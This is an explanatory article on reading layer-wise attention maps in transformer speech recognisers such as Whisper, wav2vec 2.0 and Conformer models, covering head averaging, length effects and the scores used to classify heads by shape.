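# Interpreting layer-wise attention patterns in transformer speech models

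## What an attention map of a speech model shows

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by mixing information between its positions, a step called attention. It computes the weights for this mixing afresh for every input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most current speech-to-text systems build on it. An attention map shows the weights for one input, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. Researchers plot these maps because the model computes the weights anyway, and because a bright line seems to show where the model takes its information from. They disagree about how accurate that impression is, partly because of how the maps are produced.

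### From sound to frames

Digital sound is a sequence of pressure measurements, 16,000 a second in most speech models. That is far too many positions for attention, which compares every position with every other, so a model first shortens the sequence. Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, which it moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. Two small convolution layers (filters that slide along the sequence and combine neighbouring values) then halve the rate, leaving one vector of numbers for each 20-millisecond step, or frame. Whisper works on 30-second segments, so its encoder, the part that processes the sound, has 1,500 positions.

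Other models reach a similar rate in a different way. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that passes the raw measurements through seven convolution layers. Together, the layers move forward 320 measurements at a time, which is again 20 milliseconds, and each output covers about 25 milliseconds of sound. Longer steps are also common. *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Shim, Choi and Sung, 2022) gives 40 milliseconds as a widely used value, at which half a minute of speech comes to about 750 frames.

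### From frames to weights

Inside an attention layer the model multiplies the vector of each frame $x_i$ by three learned matrices. The products are a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of frame $i$ and the key of frame $j$ together determine how much $i$ takes from $j$; the value of $j$ is what it takes. For a recording of $T$ frames and vectors of length $d$,

$$A[i,j]=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}A[i,j]\,v_j .$$

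The matrix $A$ is the attention map and $o_i$ is the output for frame $i$. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a frame in a three-frame recording has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the three keys, its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, so the map preserves only the differences between scores within a row. A frame's weights sum to one even when nothing in the recording is relevant to it.

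Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d=64$, a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. The gradients then become extremely small and training stalls.

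Speech favours certain patterns from the start. Neighbouring frames often belong to the same sound and so resemble one another, and *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models*, a 2018 paper of that title, notes that the similarity score will pick them out, along with similar sounds elsewhere in the utterance. Similarity alone carries no sense of order, however. If someone shuffles the frames, plain self-attention returns the same outputs, shuffled in the same way, a property that the monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves. Every practical model therefore adds information about position. Whisper adds a pattern of sine waves to the frames before the first layer. The model of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, puts it into the score itself, which becomes

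$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+r_{i-j},$$

where $r_{i-j}$ depends on the distance and direction between the two frames, and also, through a learned gate, on the content of frame $i$. A bright line near the diagonal of a WavLM map could thus come from similar sounds or from the added term. The map contains only the combined result.

### Reading rows and columns

Row $i$ of the map is a probability distribution that shows how frame $i$ divides its attention, so it sums to one. The sum of column $j$ measures how much attention frame $j$ receives from the whole recording, and it can lie anywhere between zero and $T$.

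*Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (Yang, Liu and Lee, 2020) plots attending frames down the page and attended frames across it, with the first frame in the upper-left corner. In this layout, weight on the main diagonal is attention from a frame to itself, weight to the left goes to earlier sound, and weight to the right goes to later sound. A line parallel to the diagonal and one cell to its left means that every frame attends to the one before it. A vertical line means that frames throughout the recording attend to the same spot, and an even tint means that they attend a little to everything. The tint can be hard to see. Attention spread evenly over Whisper's 1,500 positions puts about 0.0007 in each cell, which looks like zero on an ordinary colour scale.

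Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own three matrices and so its own map. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads because a single head has to average everything it takes in, whereas several can attend to different positions for different purposes. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. A model stacks many layers, each working on the output of the one below, so above the first layer a column of the map refers to a position whose vector already contains information from other positions.

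The largest Whisper model has 32 encoder layers with 20 heads each, so a single recording produces 640 encoder maps. Each map has 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns, for a total of about 1.4 billion weights for half a minute of sound. No one looks at all of them, so every published figure is a selection or a summary.

### Which models have which maps

Self-supervised encoders learn from audio without transcripts. Pre-training hides some frames, and the model uses the rest to infer what is missing. *Mockingjay* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the hidden frames, and it hides several in a row because a single missing frame is too easy to fill in from its neighbours. wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of all frames and learns to distinguish the correct sound unit for each gap from 100 wrong ones. WavLM predicts a category label for each hidden frame, and part of its training material has noise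 or a second voice mixed in. All three models have only an encoder, so their maps all show self-attention, in which frames attend to frames of the same recording.

The simplest way to make a recogniser out of such an encoder is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method introduced by Graves and colleagues in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). At every frame, the model assigns a probability to each letter or word piece and to a "blank". Training raises the total probability of all the frame-by-frame label sequences that give the correct transcript once repeats are merged and blanks removed. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), whose recognisers cover more than 1,600 languages, the CTC version is a speech encoder plus one linear layer. *Self-Attention Networks for Connectionist Temporal Classification in Speech Recognition* (2019) likewise converts each frame of the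 encoder's output directly into label scores. Because a CTC model has no separate component to generate the text, it has no attention map that links words to sound.

Encoder-decoder recognisers such as Whisper have a decoder that produces the transcript piece by piece. Each decoder layer contains two kinds of attention. In self-attention, each piece of text attends to itself and the text before it. The model gives later positions zero weight, so half of the map is always empty. In cross-attention, each piece of text attends to the encoder's output. This map has a row for each piece of text and a column for each frame, and it is the usual candidate for showing which sound led to which word. One version of Omnilingual ASR instead feeds sound and text into the decoder as one sequence, so attention from text to sound occupies a rectangle inside the decoder's self-attention map.

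The Conformer is a design for encoder layers that works with any of these outputs. In *Conformer*, Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) placed a convolution after the self-attention in each layer, with a small feed-forward network before the self-attention and another after the convolution. The convolution also moves information between frames, but attention maps don't show this movement. In the Conformer recognisers that Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) study in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, the convolution spans 31 frames of 40 milliseconds, so every layer can mix about 1.2 seconds of surrounding sound without attention.

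All of these types are in current use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, counted the designs of 74 open-source recognisers as of March 2026. Hybrids were counted twice, giving 78 pairings of encoder and output method. Of these, 28 had a Conformer-type encoder, 25 had Whisper's and 15 had a self-supervised one. CTC produced the output in 26 pairings and a transducer in another 8. A transducer replaces the attention-based decoder with a small, usually recurrent network, so these 34 pairings offer only encoder self-attention maps. In *PazaBench* (2026), a comparison of recognisers on African languages, the difference in character error rate between encoder-only models and those built around a large language model was negligible.

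Designers can fix much of an attention map in advance. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest recogniser on that leaderboard in September 2026. To save computation, the model cuts the sequence into chunks of 128 frames and allows attention only within a chunk, so every map is a row of squares along the diagonal, whatever the model has learned. The first two layers each halve the frame rate, so 10 seconds of speech occupy 500 positions in the first layer, 250 in the second and 125 from the third on.

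| Model | Step between frames | Encoder layers × heads | Maps for one recording | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay, large version | three input frames joined into one | 12 × 12 | 144 self-attention | Liu and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0, base version | 20 ms | 12 × 8 | 96 self-attention | Baevski and colleagues |
| Granite 5.0 TurboCTC | 20, 40, then 80 ms | 16 × 8 | 128 self-attention, all in squares | Kingsbury and colleagues |
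| Conformer recogniser, base version | 40 ms | 12 × 8 | 96 encoder, 48 decoder, 48 cross-attention | Papi and colleagues |
| Whisper, large version | 20 ms | 32 × 20 | 640 encoder, 640 decoder, 640 cross-attention | Radford and colleagues |

### One head, or the mean of many

Extracting attention weights mostly involves changing software settings. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), a study of speech decoding from brain recordings, changed one option in PyTorch's attention module and set `output_attentions=True` for a component from the Hugging Face library. Fast attention routines make the weights harder to extract. The one in Granite returns only the weighted sum, so an analyst has to switch to a slower version to see the map.

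The simplest attention map plots one head on one recording. It involves no averaging, but the chosen head or recording may not be typical. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) addresses this by printing every head of layers 1, 5 and 12 for a single sample. For each shape they describe, Yang and colleagues show a typical head next to the most extreme one they could find. They also report that a head keeps the same general shape across recordings, which is the main justification for using one recording to represent many. The brain-recording study prints 20 randomly chosen trials, which guards against selective examples better than most papers do.

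*Aligner-Encoders* (2025) follows "the same head" through different layers of a 17-layer encoder. But head 3 of layer 4 and head 3 of layer 5 have separate matrices, and nothing in training ties them together. They share a number only because of the order in which the heads are stored.

To condense the picture, many papers take a mean. Papi and colleagues give the general formula for cross-attention, and it applies equally to self-attention. Let $S$ be any chosen set of layer-and-head pairs, and let $A_h^{(\ell)}$ be the map of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Then

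$$\bar{A}^{(S)}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in S}A_h^{(\ell)} .$$

If $S$ contains all heads of one layer, the result is the layer's mean map, the most common kind in the literature. If it contains the same head number from every layer, the result is a mean over layers for that number, with the drawback just described. If it contains every head in the model, one map represents the whole model. Only maps of the same size can be averaged, so Granite's maps must be rescaled before taking a mean over all its layers.

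Each row of a head's attention map sums to one, so the rows of the mean across heads do too, and the mean looks like the map of a single head. But the model never computes this mean. It concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which can give one head far more influence than another, whereas the mean weights all heads equally.

Two small cases show what can go wrong. Take a head in which every frame attends only to the frame before it, and another in which every frame attends only to the frame after it. On a recording of five frames, the three middle rows of their mean are

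$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5&0&0\\0&0.5&0&0.5&0\\0&0&0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The plot shows two parallel stripes with an empty main diagonal between them. The layer has no head that compares each frame with both neighbours, but a reader would infer one from the plot. The case is plausible, since Yang and colleagues found that all the sharply focused diagonal heads in their Mockingjay models were shifted to one side of the main diagonal or the other.

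For the other case, take a head in which each of four frames attends only to itself, and one that spreads its attention evenly, with 0.25 in every cell. The mean is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.125&0.125&0.125\\0.125&0.625&0.125&0.125\\0.125&0.125&0.625&0.125\\0.125&0.125&0.125&0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither of the two heads behaves like their mean, which looks like a moderately local head that also pays some attention to the rest of the recording. Two identical heads with these weights would produce the same mean, as would infinitely many other combinations, so no one can recover the individual heads from the mean.

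Averaging attention across heads is harmless when the heads agree. *Aligner-Encoders* found that every head in layers 14 and 15 performed the same operation on every input examined, so it plots the mean of all heads in layer 15. Examining the heads separately before averaging them, as this paper does, is the right approach. Averaging can even be useful for aligning text with sound, where Papi and colleagues found that it brought attention closer to other measures of relevance.

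### Recordings of different length

Attention maps are also hard to average over recordings. At 20 milliseconds a frame, a 4-second recording gives a map of 200 by 200 cells and a 10-second recording gives one of 500 by 500, so the two cannot be averaged cell by cell. Trimming or padding the maps to one size makes an average possible, but the same cell may not correspond to the same sound in each recording. For example, Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so its encoder maps always match in size, but frame 700 may fall in a vowel in one recording and in the silent padding of another.

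One remedy is to express position as a fraction of the recording's length and stretch every map onto the same grid. This lines up features tied to the beginning or end of an utterance, but not features tied to a fixed span of time. A head that attends five frames back spans 2.5 percent of the 4-second recording and 1 percent of the 10-second one, so it appears more local in the longer recording although its behaviour has not changed. Shim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both divide distance by length when they score how diagonal a head is, so their scores depend partly on the length of the test recordings.

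Another is to give up absolute position and keep only the offset between two frames. For each offset $\delta$, the analyst averages the weights along one line parallel to the main diagonal:

$$p(\delta)=\frac{1}{T-|\delta|}\sum_{i}A[i,i+\delta],$$

where $i$ runs over the frames for which $i+\delta$ still lies inside the recording. The result is a curve, and curves from recordings of any length can be averaged offset by offset. It preserves real time, so five frames back is always 100 milliseconds. It also destroys vertical lines. A single frame that draws attention from everywhere lies at a different offset from each attending frame, and on the curve it becomes hard to tell from attention spread thinly over the whole recording.

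Researchers who study speech models usually don't average maps. Yang and colleagues, like Shim and colleagues, compute a score for each map and then average the scores over the corpus. Averaging the maps first can give a different result. Attention entropy, which measures in bits how widely a row spreads its weight, is 0 for the self-attending head in the four-frame case and 2 for the even one, for an average of 1. The entropy of their mean map is about 1.55. Averaging maps never lowers entropy below the average of the individual maps, so a layer's mean map can look more diffuse than its heads are on average. The average distance between attending and attended frames does not depend on the order of the steps, and is 0.625 frames either way.

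Both teams also use a grid whose size doesn't depend on the recording's length. They label every frame with its phoneme (speech sound), then add up the attention from frames of one phoneme to frames of another. Yang and colleagues get 39 rows and columns, and Shim and colleagues get 36, for any recording and any corpus. Raw totals would mostly reflect how common each sound is, especially silence, so Yang and colleagues report how far each total departs from the frequency of that pair in the corpus. Shim and colleagues divide by the number of frames of each phoneme. They also leave out attention within an unbroken stretch of the same sound, which would otherwise favour heads that attend to neighbouring frames. The grid doesn't show how far apart in time the frames are, so attention from an "s" to a "z" lands in the same cell whether the two are 40 milliseconds or two seconds apart.

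## The recurring shapes and the scores used to sort them

Most attention maps from speech encoders resemble one of a few shapes. In 2020, Yang and colleagues plotted the heads of their Mockingjay models and named three of these shapes global, vertical and diagonal. Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection*, still describe heads in these terms, as diffuse, reference-point and local. Clear examples are easy to recognise in a plot, but a model can have hundreds of heads, many with unclear patterns, so researchers also score the maps and sort the heads by their scores.

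### What the rows do in each shape

In a global head, every row of the attention matrix is nearly flat. Each frame attends almost equally to the whole recording, so its output is close to the average of all the value vectors and nearly the same as every other frame's output.

In a vertical head, every row peaks in the same few columns. All frames again receive nearly the same information, but here it comes from a few moments in the recording. Those moments differ between recordings, so the stripes change position from one map to the next, though the pattern stays vertical.

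In a diagonal head, the peak moves with the row, so each frame receives different information from its own neighbourhood. A head on the exact main diagonal mixes little information between frames, while a shifted diagonal brings in the sound just before or after each frame. In a block-diagonal map, a run of consecutive frames attends to one shared stretch of sound (usually the run itself), and the next run attends to the next stretch. Frames within a block exchange information with one another but not with frames outside it. Yang and colleagues count block-diagonal heads as diagonal.

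All of the sharply focused heads that Yang and colleagues found are shifted off the exact main diagonal. They trained three models that differed only in whether pre-training hid three, six or nine consecutive frames at a time, and the shift was larger when the hidden span was longer. They tentatively suggest that the models attend to more distant frames to get useful information. This fits the training task, because a hidden frame contains no information about its own content, and the nearest intact frame is five steps from the middle of a nine-frame span but two steps from the middle of a three-frame span.

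Recognisers trained on transcripts can behave differently. In *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues plotted the attention of a 12-layer recogniser. Two of the four heads in its top layer attended almost exactly along the main diagonal, so the shift probably comes from training on masked sound rather than from speech itself.

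### Globalness, verticality and diagonality

Yang and colleagues gave each shape its own score. Two of the three use entropy, which for a row of weights $p$ is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}p_j\log_2 p_j .$$

It is 0 bits when all the weight sits in one cell and $\log_2 T$ bits when the weight is even over $T$ frames. Writing $A_u$ for the map of head $h$ on recording $u$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ for the average over a corpus, the scores are

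$$G(h)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H\big(A_u[i,:]\big)\right],$$

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[-H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_u[i,:]\right)\right],$$

$$D(h)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}|i-j|\,A_u[i,j]\right].$$

Globalness $G$ is the average entropy of the rows, so it is high when individual frames spread their attention widely. Verticality $V$ is the negative entropy of the row obtained by averaging all the rows. This averaged row shows each column's share of the total attention, so $V$ is close to its maximum of 0 when a few columns receive nearly all of it. Diagonality $D$ is the negative of the average distance between attending and attended frames, measured as a fraction of the recording's length. It reaches 0 only when every frame attends only to itself.

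### Other scores for diagonals

Zhang and colleagues defined diagonality differently. They first give each row a centrality,

$$C_i=1-\frac{\sum_{j}A[i,j]\,|i-j|}{\max_{j}|i-j|},$$

and then average $C_i$ over all rows. The denominator is the greatest distance available to that particular frame. For a frame at the start of the recording this is the whole length, but for one in the middle it is only half the length, so attending ten frames away costs a middle frame about twice as much.

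The cumulative attention diagonality of Shim and colleagues looks more complicated:

$$\mathrm{CAD}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}A[i,j]\;\mathbb{I}\big[\,|i-j|\le r(T-1)\,\big]\,dr .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula opens a window around the diagonal, measures the share of attention inside it, widens the window until it covers the whole map, and averages the share over all the widths. But a weight at distance $|i-j|$ enters the window once $r$ reaches $|i-j|/(T-1)$, and it counts from then on. The integral therefore comes to

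$$\mathrm{CAD}=1-\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,A[i,j]=1+\frac{T}{T-1}\,D .$$

This is $D$ on a new scale. On any single recording, the two scores put the heads in exactly the same order.

None of these distances works for cross-attention, where the third piece of text has no reason to match the third frame. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, looked for heads that follow the timing of words, and scored a map with $K$ rows and $T$ columns by

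$$s(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert A[k,:]\rVert_2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert A[:,t]\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. A row with all its weight in one cell has a norm of 1, and a row spread evenly over $m$ cells has a norm of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the row part does much the same job as entropy. The column part is there because ideally no more than one word should claim a given stretch of sound. In practice it added little. Using the ten best heads to place word boundaries in TIMIT, a corpus of read English, Yeh and colleagues got an F1 score (which combines missed and false boundaries) of 80.7 with both parts, 80.5 with rows alone and 80.1 with plain row entropy.

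### The scores on four frames

The table uses small maps of four frames to show what the scores respond to. The first three are ideal cases: an even map with 0.25 in every cell, a map with all its weight on the main diagonal, and a map in which every frame attends only to the first. Each row of the even map has 2 bits of entropy. The distances from the diagonal add up to 20 over its sixteen cells. Multiplying by the weight of 0.25 gives 5, and dividing by $T^2=16$ and changing the sign gives a diagonality of −0.3125. The fourth map has two blocks of two frames, with 0.5 in each cell of a block. The last map, also used in the discussion of averaging heads, is the mean of the even and diagonal maps.

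| Map | Globalness (bits) | Verticality (bits) | Diagonality | Centrality-based diagonality | Cumulative diagonality | Norm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | −2 | −0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 4 |
| Main diagonal | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All weight on column one | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Two blocks | 1 | −2 | −0.125 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 5.66 |
| Mean of even and diagonal | 1.55 | −2 | −0.156 | 0.75 | 0.792 | 5.29 |

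No single score distinguishes all the patterns. Globalness is 0 for both a perfect diagonal and a perfect vertical stripe, so low entropy shows that a head is focused but not where. Verticality is the same for the even map and the diagonal, because every column receives an equal share in both. All three kinds of diagonality give similar values for the blocks and the mean map, even though the blocks keep attention strictly inside a segment and the mean map spreads some of it everywhere.

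Diagonality also depends on where a stripe falls. With all the weight on column one, it is −0.375, below the even map. Moving the stripe to column two raises it to −0.25, above the even map, although the head is no more diagonal. The norm score does not depend on which way a diagonal runs. A diagonal from the lower left to the upper right also scores 8, though in cross-attention it would mean that the text follows the sound backwards.

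### A score of 0.56 with no diagonal

A scale from 0 to 1 invites the reader to take 0 as "no diagonal". For the centrality-based score this is wrong. It reaches 0 only if every frame puts all its weight on the frame farthest away, which no one expects a speech model to do. The natural baseline is an even map, and on a long recording its score can be worked out exactly. For a frame at fraction $x$ of the recording, the average distance to all frames is $(x^2+(1-x)^2)/2$ and the greatest distance is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. Averaging over all frames gives

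$$1-\int_0^1\frac{x^2+(1-x)^2}{2\max(x,\,1-x)}\,dx=\frac{5}{4}-\ln 2\approx 0.56 .$$

The corresponding value is 0.67 for cumulative diagonality and −0.33 for $D$.

In the 12-layer recogniser of Zhang and colleagues, the heads of the lowest layer have diagonality scores between 0.533 and 0.612, with an average of 0.575. That average is about what a featureless map would score, although it sounds moderately diagonal on a scale from 0 to 1. A single vertical stripe down the middle of a long map scores 0.69, higher than the average of any of the five lowest layers.

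A low score is just as ambiguous. *Branchformer* (2022) proposes an encoder that runs attention alongside a second, local branch, and uses the same formula to compare this encoder's attention with an ordinary transformer's. The ordinary transformer's maps are more diagonal, and the paper infers that the new encoder's attention extracts more global relationships. That inference is reasonable if "global" means "farther away", but the score only measures distance. Distinguishing a frame that attends broadly from one that attends sharply to a single distant frame would require measuring entropy as well.

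### Scoring an average is not averaging the scores

Entropy and the norm score both make a mean map look too diffuse. The mean map's entropy is 1.55 bits in the table, against an average of 1 for the two heads, and its norm score is 5.29, against an average of 6.

Averaging the maps before scoring also distorts verticality, though this example doesn't show it. Two heads with perfect stripes in different columns each score 0, but their mean map has two half-strength stripes and scores −1. The three diagonality measures, like average distance, give the same result whether averaging comes before or after scoring.

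Averaging the scores avoids this error but can still hide differences between heads. In layer 6 of the recogniser just mentioned, the four heads score 0.987, 0.982, 0.686 and 0.631, so the layer's average of 0.821 is not close to any of them.

### One class for every head

Scores in bits can't be compared directly with scores in fractions of a recording, so Yang and colleagues classify heads by rank. They rank all of a model's heads separately by globalness, verticality and diagonality, then assign each head to the class where it ranks highest. For example, a head that ranks 40th for globalness, 45th for verticality and 90th for diagonality is classified as global.

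This has two awkward consequences. Every head gets a class, even one that stands out on no list, and that class depends on the other heads in the model. The head at the top of the globalness list counts as global (unless it also tops another list) even if every head in the model is sharply focused. The same attention map could therefore change class in a different model.

Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, applied the three scores to English and Turkish versions of TERA, a successor of Mockingjay. Most of the 36 heads in each version fitted the three classes reasonably well, but some were block-diagonal or "vertical-diagonal". They kept to the three classes for simplicity. If, for example, each of four frames gives half its weight to itself and half to the first frame, the map has a globalness of 0.75,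 a verticality of −1.55 and a diagonality of −0.19. Each value lies between the extremes in the table, so the head's class depends on how it ranks against the other heads on each score.

A rule based on shares of attention can put such heads in their own class. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) does this for text models, where many heads combine a diagonal with an attention sink, a position that draws much attention from everywhere although it carries little relevant content. A head counts as combining a sink and a lower diagonal if the two patterns together receive at least 60 percent of its attention and the diagonal receives at least 10 percent of that share. The percentages are arbitrary, but they are stated and don't depend on the other heads. A head that meets no threshold can also stay unclassified, which seems more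 honest than forcing it into the nearest class.

### When the plot and the score disagree

A map can show a clear diagonal and still get a low score. Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) saw this in the lower layers of a model that translates speech directly into text in another language, in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*. The values outside the diagonal may be spread too thinly to see in the plot. The paper scores contributions, which combine the attention weights with the vectors they multiply, but the same explanation applies to plain attention.

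A plot can make attention look much more diagonal than it is. In a map of 1,500 frames where every frame gives 0.3 of its attention to itself and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the rest, each diagonal cell is more than 600 times as bright as any other cell. The plot therefore shows a thin line on a seemingly empty background, even though 70 percent of the attention is off the diagonal. The centrality-based score for this map is 0.69, which is a better guide than the plot to where the attention goes, but a vertical stripe down the middle gets the same score to two decimals.

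Scores also depend on how the attention maps are prepared. Shim and colleagues found that silent frames sometimes took up so much attention that the analysis became difficult, so they removed these frames and rescaled each row to sum to one. A frame that gives 0.6 of its attention to silence, 0.3 to itself and 0.1 to other speech then appears to give 0.75 to itself. Removing silence is defensible for studying how speech frames relate to one another, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with those from studies that keep it.

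### Longer recordings change the scores

All of these scores depend on the number of frames. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all frames has 7.6 bits of entropy on 200 frames and 9.0 bits on 500. Doubling the number of frames, either by doubling the length of the recording or by halving the step between frames, adds one bit to the head's globalness and subtracts one bit from its verticality. A head that attends over a fixed distance scores as more diagonal on a longer recording. The norm score is a sum over rows and columns, so it also grows with the number of frames. This is not a problem for Yeh and colleagues, because they compare only heads on the same recording.

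The comparison by Gopinath and Rodriguez is less well protected. Averaged over ten recordings in each language, they report these scores:

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Globalness | 5.56 | 4.49 |
| Verticality | −6.92 | −5.85 |
| Diagonality | −0.118 | −0.250 |

They conclude that the Turkish heads are on average less global, more vertical and less diagonal. But they also note that the English utterances are longer, and a difference in length would shift all three averages in the same directions. The gap is 1.07 in both entropy-based scores. Heads that spread their attention evenly would show this gap if the English recordings were about 2.1 times as long, assuming the entropies are in bits, or 2.9 times as long if they use natural logarithms. The two models may still differ, but these averages can't separate such a difference from the effect of length.

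Mallat and colleagues crop every recording to 4 seconds, so that every map has 199 frames and differences in length cannot affect entropy. This control matters because the entropy differences they report between genuine and synthetic speech are at most 0.15 bits in WavLM. The entropy of a head that attends evenly to all frames rises by that much when a recording becomes 11 percent longer.

Alastruey and colleagues tried to fix the cumulative score instead. They point out that increasing its window by 0.1 adds 2 positions in a sequence of 11 but 20 in a sequence of 101, so they widen the window by whole positions. The share of attention inside a window of nine positions, for example, is then comparable across recordings. However, their summary score is the area under the whole curve, up to windows that cover the entire sequence, so it still depends on sequence length.

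Masks distort the scores in a similar way. If attention were even inside each of the Granite recogniser's 128-frame chunks, a one-minute recording would still have a cumulative diagonality of about 0.94. A plot of the attention map can then be more useful than the score. *Do we really need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?* (2026) plots the mean map of each layer in a 12-layer Conformer that transcribes speech chunk by chunk as it arrives. Every layer shows narrow bands around the main diagonal, strongest near the centre of the chunk. Even attention within the mask would have produced evenly filled squares, so the bands reflect how the model distributes its attention within each chunk.

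### Four groups instead of three

Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Input-Independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, grouped attention maps without scoring each shape. They studied a six-layer self-supervised model with 12 heads. Each map had 500 rows and 500 columns, which they wrote as a list of 250,000 numbers. They reduced this list to 900 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then used t-SNE to reduce the 900 numbers to two, which placed maps with similar numbers close together on a plane.

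Wu and colleagues use this plot and the maps themselves to describe four groups: diagonal, sparse, increasing and decreasing. Two of the 12 heads produced diagonal maps and three usually produced sparse ones. The other seven produced maps with vertical stripes, which grew stronger from left to right in some heads and weaker in others.

The diagonal group matches the diagonal class of Yang and colleagues. The increasing and decreasing groups divide heads that Yang and colleagues would class as vertical, or as global if the slope is gentle. The sparse group has no obvious counterpart. When Wu and colleagues later built a model with ready-made attention maps, they used small random numbers for the sparse heads, which suggests that these heads are closer to noisy global heads than their name implies.

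The split between increasing and decreasing heads adds information that none of the scores above can capture, because each score stays the same when time is reversed. For example, a four-frame map whose rows are all (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) favours the end of the recording, while one whose rows are all (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) favours the start. Both have a globalness of 1.85, a verticality of −1.85 and a diagonality of −0.3125, and their other scores match too. For the same reason, the scores cannot distinguish a diagonal shifted towards earlier sound from one shifted towards later sound.

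The evidence for exactly four groups is weaker. The colours in the t-SNE plot mark the 12 heads, not the groups. The researchers named the groups by looking at the maps, and no algorithm determined that there were four. The method compares maps cell by cell. A sharp main diagonal and the same diagonal shifted by one frame have no bright cell in common, so by this measure they are about as different as a diagonal and a stripe, which share only the cell where they cross. A vertical head whose stripes move with the content of the recording can end up scattered across the plot. Wu and colleagues report that their model's ready-made maps still looked much the same after training, and take this as a sign that the set may be expressive enough. But training starts from those maps, so the resemblance is weak evidence of which shapes a model would develop without them.

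With larger collections of attention maps, researchers can rely less on visual inspection. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) criticise hand-made rules, citing Gopinath and Rodriguez, because they don't scale and may miss new or subtle patterns. They trained an image network on 72 million attention maps from models that write computer code, hiding half of each map and having the network fill in the missing part. They then clustered the network's internal representations of the maps. Two of their preparation steps would also matter for speech. They took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise a few very large weights dominated and the network failed to reconstruct the hidden parts. They also cut every input to exactly 256 tokens so that all maps had the same size.

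## The view that each shape marks a function

Sorting heads by shape is most useful if the shape indicates what a head does, and Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In their account, block-diagonal heads follow the phonemes, vertical heads pick out or avoid particular sounds, and global heads matter least. Shim and colleagues similarly claim that in speech recognisers, some heads bring together similar sounds from across the recording and others combine neighbouring frames into text. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2024 and comes from fairly small models. Later studies have retested parts of it, with mixed results.

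### A head for sibilants and a head for silence

*Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* makes an early version of the claim, based on the eight heads in the first layer of a recogniser. For each head, the paper averages the rows of the attention map to get the attention each frame receives, then correlates this with how closely each frame matches each phoneme. One head's attention correlated mostly with "s", "th" and "z", another's with silence, and a third's with "b", "g" and "d", the nasals and the sounds in "you". The paper describes this as a linguistically plausible division of labour.

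The categories are looser than that phrase suggests. The researchers assigned them by hand after looking at the top phonemes for each head, and they report removing four outliers. They also give the entropy of each head's correlation scores, which is low when a few phonemes dominate. It is 3.7 for both the first head labelled "sibilants" and the one labelled "unfocused". Only the silence head clearly stands out, at 1.9, but it may be following position rather than sound, since it seems to attend to the end of the utterance, where silence usually falls.

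To test whether attention contributed anything, the researchers trained a version in which each frame could attend only to itself. Its word error rate was 1.25 percentage points higher than the baseline of about 17 percent. Attention to other frames therefore helps this recogniser, but the test doesn't link the benefit to sibilants, nasals or any other category.

### Phoneme boundaries from a single map

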